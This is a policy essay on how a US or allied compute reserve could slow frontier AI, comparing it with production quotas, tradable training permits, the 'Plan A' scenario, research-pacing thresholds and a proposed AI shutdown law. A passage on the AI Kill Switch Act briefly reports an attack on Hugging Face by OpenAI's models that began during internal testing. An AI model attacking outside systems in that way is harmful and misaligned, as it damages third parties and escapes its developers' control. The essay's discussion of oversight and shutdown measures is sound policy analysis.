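China is the main maker of AI chips outside the American-led supply chain. An American export official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations forecast that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. Actual output may have been higher, and a reserve would bring Chinese makers new customers. Foreign governments would probably notice a large expansion early, because Chinese factories still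 import much of their equipment. The equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

Smuggling accounts for fewer chips overall. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the assumed $50,000 a chip, Nvidia now sells about 8.6 million a year, so 140,000 would be less than 2% of its sales. They would matter much more if one developer had them all. For comparison, OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas ran an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips in December 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang admitted under oath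 that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but said the company had obeyed the law (The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*).

Inspectors with a register of serial numbers could find out which chips had gone missing. They can also work out roughly where a chip is by sending it an encrypted message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the message. A chip that never replies may be in China or may just be switched off. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location tracking for advanced chips. Nvidia has announced that it will make some overseas cloud companies verify where its chips are, as Lau and colleagues reported.

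Data centres abroad are a bigger gap if an American reserve buys only chips meant for American customers. About a quarter of the world's high-performance AI compute was outside the United States in 2025, by Carnegie's figures, and that share would grow as developers moved to where they could get chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, and that a large project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. A developer that moved to the Emirates to avoid a shortage would therefore lose no time on construction. Observers would be able to spot such a site in advance from power connections and satellite images. A reserve that bought chips at the factory would close this gap, because foreign sites would need its chips too.

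A developer can also rent chips abroad without building anything. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies did this after American rules stopped them from buying the best chips, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That could power about 1.4 million GB300 chips, though some of the capacity surely went to other work. Satellite images can't show who is renting, so officials need customer records. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

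Companies would also try to buy chips before the reserve opened. In 2023, Chinese internet companies expecting tighter American controls ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. A rush can't create many extra chips when factories are already full, but it can bring deliveries forward. In the earlier stock model, makers deliver 40 units in the first six months, and the reserve withholds half. If makers shipped a tenth of those units before opening day, the reserve would withhold 18 units instead of 20, and users would gain 2 units, a tenth of what the reserve meant to withhold. Long contracts could weaken the reserve more. If the law honoured every contract signed before it passed, buyers could tie up years of production while Congress was still debating. Some of this would show up in company accounts, which list inventories and purchase commitments. The law could discourage it by deducting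 chips delivered after the bill's introduction from a buyer's later allotment.

Gaming cards are the last resort for AI developers. Nvidia's revenue outside data centres, which includes chips for cars and workstations, was about $8.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, less than 8% of its data-centre revenue. Gaming cards offer a lot of raw computing for the money, but Nvidia's RTX 5090 has about a sixth of a B200's memory and no fast direct link to other cards. Developers could much more easily use such cards to run small models or produce training data than to train a frontier model. A bulk purchase would also be easy to notice, because a hundred thousand RTX 5090s draw almost 58 megawatts and gamers would complain about the shortage, as they did when cryptocurrency miners bought up cards in 2021.

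### A worked example of leakage

Suppose makers deliver 100 chips a year and the reserve covers 80 of them. If it withholds half of those, total deliveries fall by 40%. But if the uncovered producers respond to the unmet demand by raising their output by a quarter, from 20 chips to 25, users get 65 chips and deliveries fall by only 35%. The fall equals the covered share times the share withheld, minus the uncovered share times its growth, or 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35.

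| Rise in uncovered output | Total deliveries | Fall in deliveries | Covered buyers' chips for each uncovered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 100 | none | 4 |
| None | 60 | 40% | 2 |
| A quarter | 65 | 35% | 1.6 |
| A half | 70 | 30% | 1.3 |
| Doubles | 80 | 20% | 1 |

The 25 uncovered chips hardly matter if thousands of small users share them, because the frontier developers still lose half their supply. But if one determined rival gets all 25, it has more new chips than it would have had without the reserve, while its competitors lose half of theirs.

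That rival could be American. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google has about a quarter of global AI computing power, so a reserve that couldn't take Google's TPUs would come close to this example. Huawei is much further behind. If its output is 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, the same policy would cut Nvidia's advantage in new chips available to users from 25:1 to 10:1.

Each side's total stock of chips changes more slowly. Suppose the covered developers start with 80 units of installed compute and the rival with 20, and world capacity would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year. Without a reserve, they end the year with 264 and 66 units. With the reserve, they end it with 172 and 77.5. At the normal growth rate, the rival would need about 14 months to reach the covered developers' year-end level without the reserve, and eight months with it. The reserve leaves the covered developers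 4.3 months behind where they would have been and the rival 1.6 months ahead.

### Slowing down alone

In this example, the government has given up six months of its lead for a delay of about four months. If it had withheld every covered chip, the leaders would have 80 units and the rival 77.5, leaving almost no lead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think an authoritarian lead in AI would be dangerous, because such governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, which raises the risk of a catastrophic accident. If they are right, a slowdown that worked exactly as intended at home could still make AI more dangerous.

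One reply is that a large lead is useful partly because it gives its holder time to be careful. Developers who are 14 months ahead can spend six on testing and still be eight months ahead. A second year of the same policy would cut the lead to a little under six months, and the lead would settle near five if the rival's output stayed only a quarter above normal. These figures measure compute, and the lead in models may be much smaller because a rival can copy published methods and train on the outputs of other companies' models. But copying also helps the case for a reserve, since a rival that depends on the leaders' work would slow down when they did.

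A reserve also has an advantage over a production quota here, because it still has the chips. After the first year, it holds 92 units. If it released them all, the leaders would again have 264 units and the lead would return to about 12 months, provided someone had built data centres for the chips. The leaders would still have missed a year of experiments.

The board could announce that it will withhold less whenever a rival gets close. This would reassure voters who worry about China but also let the rival end the slowdown by buying or making more chips. I would be cautious about relying on this rule unless the members could also limit the rival's supply.

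### American export law in December 2026

The United States already tries to limit China's supply. It requires a licence for any advanced AI chip meant for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chip is going. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some sales to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the product and that making it for China won't take factory capacity from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). A reserve that caused a US shortage would make this hard to certify, so it would probably block those exports too.

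Lau and colleagues reported that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the most advanced chip it could sell in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on publication, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

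The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That equals about 750 H100s, which would take almost 11 years at 40% of their top speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, an amount of training compute that Belfield describes as a common threshold for extra government scrutiny. So the computing power that one site may provide without a licence is too little to train a frontier model. Sites that operate as a single pool count together, but a company might rent 700 chips at each of 20 separate sites and use all 14,000 to produce training data, because that work doesn't require the sites to be linked.

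Exporters must also obtain information about a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough, the law presumes that the exporter knows about any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A reserve could use the same presumption against tenants who hide their customers. It should be more careful about copying the exemption for systems that recommend products or content. Operators could later use the exempt chips to train models, and inspectors would have to catch the change.

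The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight list a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions or tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

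American law also requires chip plants and packaging companies, including foreign ones, to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips, unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. The United States claims this power over foreign factories because they use American technology. A reserve could build on these rules to stop TSMC from supplying anyone else, including foreign buyers beyond the reach of an American purchasing agency.

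Export controls have a less secure legal basis for rented computing than for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security previously advised that providing computing capacity was not itself subject to its export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it more authority. The government now claims that some of this rental has been illegal since 2023. A reserve's own statute should cover rental explicitly so that its lawyers don't have to prove in court that the law applies to it.

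Congress may tighten the law further. In early December, House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. In the version Lau and colleagues describe, the AI Overwatch Act would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Chip Security Act deals with tracking the location of chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing China's chip-making equipment.

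Export controls also have a long-term drawback. The Business Times repeats Huang's argument that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Controls on chip-making equipment could slow Huawei's growth, but only until China can make equivalent machines.

### Who would have to join

The supply chain makes a small coalition possible. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The United States and Taiwan could together cover most finished chips, because American companies design these chips and TSMC makes and packages most of them. South Korea would also need to join, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-speed memory used in AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan matter more for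 preventing a rival supply, because their companies make equipment that a new chip plant would need.

The United States would probably want control over releases and some assurance that its developers would stay ahead. Taiwan would want a guaranteed customer, but it might worry about where the chips were stored. Other countries have a strong interest in defending Taiwan partly because they need its factories, and a stockpile of several million chips in America would make a blockade less harmful to them. Taiwan might therefore ask to keep part of the stockpile or to receive a firmer security commitment.

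The Netherlands would want compensation if ASML had to give up its Chinese sales, and a promise that Japanese competitors wouldn't take them. South Korea would want steady orders for memory chips and a share of the AI chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list South Korea among the allies with no large, publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Countries that mostly buy chips, such as India and EU members, would want a guaranteed supply. The EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, so its governments might resent a scheme that kept their share that low.

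Several proposals use access to chips as an incentive to cooperate. Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without internationally certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. A registry of chip IDs would come first, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits.

The Biden administration tried a cruder version in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and companies could qualify for more by meeting security standards. Industry and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. A reserve that gave some members larger allotments than others would probably face similar protests. Draft American rules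 from earlier in 2026 would at least have treated large buyers differently, by attaching stricter conditions to larger orders.

Access to chips is also a weaker incentive to join when the reserve is withholding them. Suppose a country wants 10 units, can get 3 from uncovered producers, and would have to give those up to join. If the reserve withholds half of each member's chips, the country gets 5 units by joining, 2 more than it would get outside. If the reserve withholds 80%, the country gets only 2 units and does better outside. This country has a reason to leave once the reserve withholds more than 70%, and that threshold falls as Chinese production grows. A country may accept fewer chips if it expects the slowdown to make it safer, but it would get most of that benefit without joining.

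Carnegie's proposed coalition avoids this conflict because its members would build more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to speed up data-centre approvals, coordinate industrial policy, share safety research and adopt common rules for reporting incidents. They write that the need is "not for an overall acceleration" but for a shift in relative progress towards democracies. A reserve that withheld half of its members' chips and sold none to outsiders could be compatible with that aim, since it would slow everyone down, outsiders most of all. But governments that had joined to catch up in AI would struggle to explain at home why half their chips were in storage.

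China would see such a reserve as an attempt to hold it back, and would have good reason to build its own supply. To get China to slow down too, the members would have to offer it chips, inspections that applied equally to American companies, and some say over releases. The AI Overwatch Act would rule out offering China the most advanced chips.

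## Other ways to control the pace

A government could slow frontier AI without owning any chips. It could limit how many chips makers produce, ration large training runs, or order a developer to stop. Most of these methods would cost far less public money than a compute reserve, and some would also cover the chips developers already have.

### A production quota

The simplest method is a legal limit on how many AI chips makers may produce in a year. A quota that halved output would save the government the $215 billion a year it would spend to buy half of what Nvidia sells for a reserve. It would also cover Google's TPUs, which a reserve can't simply buy. Makers couldn't respond to higher prices by producing more, so private users would lose every chip the quota removed.

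Those users would bear the cost. If the price elasticity of private demand is 1, halving output doubles the price. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for AI output already seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to do the most harm to users who already struggle to afford compute, and point out that it gives the government no say over who gets the remaining chips.

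A quota is also imprecise. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. If all users lost the same share of their chips, most of the lost chips would therefore probably come from users other than frontier developers. A reserve has the same problem when it buys chips, but it can lend some of them to hospitals and universities.

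A quota might raise or lower chipmakers' profits. At its present margin, Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $322 billion a year on $430 billion of data-centre sales. If output halved and the price doubled, profit would rise to about $376 billion. If the price elasticity of demand were 2, halving output would raise the price by only 41%, and profit would fall to about $250 billion. Sastry and colleagues think a fall is more likely, because makers with so much power over prices have probably already chosen the output that earns them the most. They also expect powerful firms to keep opposing the quota.

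The government could take the extra profit itself by auctioning the right to produce chips. If the price doubled, those rights would be worth up to $215 billion a year. A reserve that bought every chip at the old price and auctioned half would only break even, but it would still own the other half.

The quota's main weakness is that it's hard to reverse. Chipmakers have little reason to build plants they may not use under a quota. Suppose output would otherwise grow by 30% every six months, from 100 to 286 in two years, but a quota holds it at 50 and nobody builds new plants. If the government then lifts the quota, chipmakers can produce only 100. If it had kept buying chips for a reserve instead, it would have bigger factories to draw on as well as the stockpile.

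A quota is a better choice than a reserve for a slowdown that the government expects to last, because there would be no stockpile to release suddenly and no growing bill for Congress to pay. But the law would have to limit total computing power, or chipmakers would put more of it into each chip.

### Tradable permits for large training runs

A permit system would control how developers use their chips. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes that a regulator decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them in each period. Developers would need tradable permits for this compute. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

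Suppose two developers each plan a training run that uses 400 units of compute, and a permit costs $1 million. The evaluators give the safer developer a multiplier of 0.5 and the other 1.5, so the first needs 200 permits and the second needs 600. The second developer could save $400 million by matching the first one's safeguards. A reserve that sets one withholding share for the whole market doesn't give developers this incentive to improve their safeguards.

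But the multiplier makes the pace harder to control. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits, developers can use about 667 units of compute when everyone's multiplier is 1.5, but 2,000 units when everyone's is 0.5. The regulator may want this, since the extra training would be safer. But to hold the pace steady, it would have to issue fewer permits as safeguards improved, which would take back part of the reward.

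Algorithmic progress causes a further problem that carbon markets don't have. A tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same harm whichever year a factory emits it, while a unit of compute trains a better model each year. If efficiency triples annually, the regulator has to cut the cap by two thirds every year just to hold effective compute constant.

Christoph would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties. If a developer could save $400 million by cheating and inspectors checked one run in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion for cheating to lose money on average. He concedes that compute is not the same as harm, that high-stakes runs are hard to define, and that developers might split their work to stay under the threshold. He also worries that governments could use the monitoring to spy on private research.

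Christoph finds the European carbon market encouraging because emissions have fallen by about 47% despite the early surplus of permits. AI regulators would have less time to correct a surplus, but they could withdraw permits automatically, as the EU's permit reserve does.

Permits work better than a reserve when developers already own enough chips for a dangerous training run. But a permit system that covers only large runs would miss most research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for the final training of released models.

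*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for a different purpose. The scheme would limit the computation companies use to run AI models, to cut emissions and let academics and smaller companies profit from efficiency. The limit might even speed up frontier AI if developers used the freed chips for training.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040.

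The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the plan's rules for chips. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would have to register and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that trained AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove what code they were running. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government stop them at any time.

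Companies such as Google would still buy the chips under these rules, and Astral Codex Ten mentions no public body that would own any. Control would come from knowing where the chips were and being able to stop them, so neither government would have to pay for a stockpile.

Plan A limits production only loosely. A review titled *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the plan as capping total production of robots and compute at "'only' 4x annual growth". The American limit in 2032 would be equivalent to 5 billion H100s. The cap wouldn't slow today's growth, because the world's AI computing capacity currently grows about 3.3-fold a year. It seems meant to restrain a future boom in which AI and robots build the factories. The plan instead slows AI by limiting what developers may train, with a near-total pause in the growth of AI's abilities around 2035.

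Letting compute grow while holding back AI creates a large overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* estimates that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033. It uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be 25 times as fast as in 2030 if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

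A reserve that limited users' compute to doubling each year would let it grow eightfold over those three years. By the same rule, an explosion would be about four times as fast. If governments also seized the chips in storage, it would be about 12 times as fast, assuming chipmakers' total output kept growing at its current rate. A reserve would therefore leave a smaller overhang than Plan A, but much of that benefit would depend on keeping the stockpile out of use.

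*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main danger. Its author expects safety to depend more on how well researchers can align AI systems with people's intentions when the explosion starts. Years of delay should improve their ability to do so. The AI Futures Project's own answer to the overhang is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country could destroy the other's chips if the deal failed. This might discourage cheating, but it would also make a false accusation very dangerous.

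Astral Codex Ten guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by only a few percent, much less than the yearly fall in the price of computing power. Ordinary users would also lose access to new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the plan bans training them after 2030. The plan would instead spread power more widely by requiring companies to publish their research. The post warns that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban and drop the publishing requirement.

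Plan A has the advantage over a reserve of dealing with the rival directly. In the earlier leakage example, a government that slowed its own developers for about four months gave up six months of its lead. If both countries slowed down, neither would have to lose ground to the other. But Plan A needs an agreement between two governments that distrust each other, and even in its own scenario, one isn't politically possible before 2028 or 2029. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require even more trust. It also relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, but would add legal bans on dangerous AI research to its limits on training.

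A reserve could start in one country or a small coalition before Plan A, which could then take over its records and inspectors. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that he now wants the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it. In the meantime, he would make companies use perhaps 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

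### Moving compute to safer work

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded with a narrower plan to encourage companies to move staff and chips into wider use or safety work if automated research crosses a danger threshold. The government would first have to specify which kinds of research are likely to cause severe harm.

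The Institute for Progress doesn't think the present level of automation justifies this. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write the guidelines in advance, including the thresholds, the human oversight required above them, and plans for moving resources without ruining the companies. It also says that under such a system AI could still improve much faster than it does today, so anyone who thinks the present pace is too fast would want something stricter.

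Moving chips from research to other uses works much faster than withholding new ones. A developer that uses 60% of its compute for research, as Anthropic appears to have done in 2025, would halve its research compute at once by cutting that share to 30%. If a reserve instead kept half of a year's new chips, developers would still have 65% of the compute they would otherwise have had at the end of that year, and they would probably protect research by cutting the compute that serves customers.

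The Institute for Progress sets five tests for policies of this kind:

- They should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- They should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They should not create a regulatory body that is likely to be misused.

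A reserve could partly meet the first two tests by renting chips cheaply to hospitals, start-ups and companies that serve finished models, while refusing to rent them for frontier training. This might speed up the spread of existing AI. But these leases would free commercial chips for frontier developers, so the reserve would have to take a larger share of the supply, which would make the third test harder to pass. If the risks never appeared, the government would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that lose value, with only the rent and the benefits to tenants in return.

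Whether a reserve passes the fourth test depends on its rules. A reserve could favour developers with good safeguards when it released chips, but a country that ran one alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. The fifth test looks the hardest to meet, because the operators would decide who got a scarce and valuable product. A small reserve that only leased chips to the public might pass most of these tests, but it would hardly affect the pace of frontier AI.

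The approach works better than a reserve when the danger comes from one kind of research and the government can monitor that research inside companies. It would be much weaker if companies could hide the research, or if the incentives were too small to make them give it up.

### Emergency shutdown orders

H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with emergencies. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful AI systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before issuing an order.

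The bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue test could exempt the newest models, because a model released in March would have earned nothing the year before, unless the department's rules treated it as a new version of an existing system.

The bill also might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others.

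A company that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in April 2026 is about $82 million a day, so a company that size could pay the fine and keep about three quarters of its revenue. A court order or criminal penalties might do more to make it comply.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, although he will by then be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

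A shutdown order is far better than a reserve at stopping a system that is already causing harm, since withholding new chips would not stop a model that was already attacking computers. But the order could also cut off hospitals and businesses that relied on the model, and an official could threaten a company with one for political reasons. It would also be a crude way to set the pace, since developers could keep training other models unless the order covered those too.

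### The instruments side by side

The ratings in this table are rough judgements and assume that each instrument works as its supporters intend.

| Instrument | Public cost | Precision | Speed of reversal | Information needed | Effect on ordinary users | Scope for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reserve | about $215 billion a year for half of Nvidia's output, before rent | low, better with leases | days to two years, depending on storage | AI risks, orders and tenants' work | higher prices, unless they can lease | high, since officials allot chips |
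| Production quota | low, or a profit if auctioned | low | years to restore output | factory output | higher prices | moderate, mainly lobbying over the cap |
| Tradable permits | low, or a profit if auctioned | moderate | one permit period | training runs and safeguards | small if only large runs count | moderate, through biased safety scores |
| Plan A | inspections and new verification technology | high if verification works | fast to halt, risky to abandon | location and use of nearly all AI chips | slightly higher prices, no new open-weight models | high, though two states share control |
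| Institute for Progress thresholds | at least $84 million a year for the federal centre, plus incentives | high | weeks or months | detailed company records | probably better access to AI | moderate |
| Shutdown order | low | high for one system | hours or days | prompt incident reports | sudden loss of service | high, since one department decides |

### Using a reserve with other instruments

A reserve takes effect slowly because it takes only new chips, so it works best with a rule that quickly limits how developers use the chips they already have. Suppose the government makes developers halve the share of compute they use for research. If their total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, their research compute will return to its original amount in about seven months. If a reserve also keeps half of the new chips, this will take about 11 months. The rule would also stop developers from making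 up for the chips they lose to the reserve by moving compute from customers to research.

A shutdown order could also work alongside a reserve. After a serious incident, the department could stop the system at once, while the reserve withheld the next chips due to the company that ran it. Investigators would then have more time before the company could train a larger replacement. The two bodies should still decide separately, so that no single official can both shut down a company's product and cut off its chip supply.

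Permits could replace some of the conditions in the reserve's leases. The reserve could sell chips without controlling how buyers used them, and the permit regulator could limit large training runs on all chips, including those bought before the reserve opened. This would spare the reserve much of the work of managing leases. But the reserve would lose the power to recall chips, which might matter if developers found a way to make dangerous progress without any run large enough to need a permit.

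A quota and a reserve overlap more, because both reduce the supply of new chips. The government could still use them in sequence, starting with a reserve while it was unsure how long the slowdown should last and switching to a quota if it decided to keep AI development slow for many years. It would then stop paying for new chips but would still have to decide what to do with the ones it had already bought.
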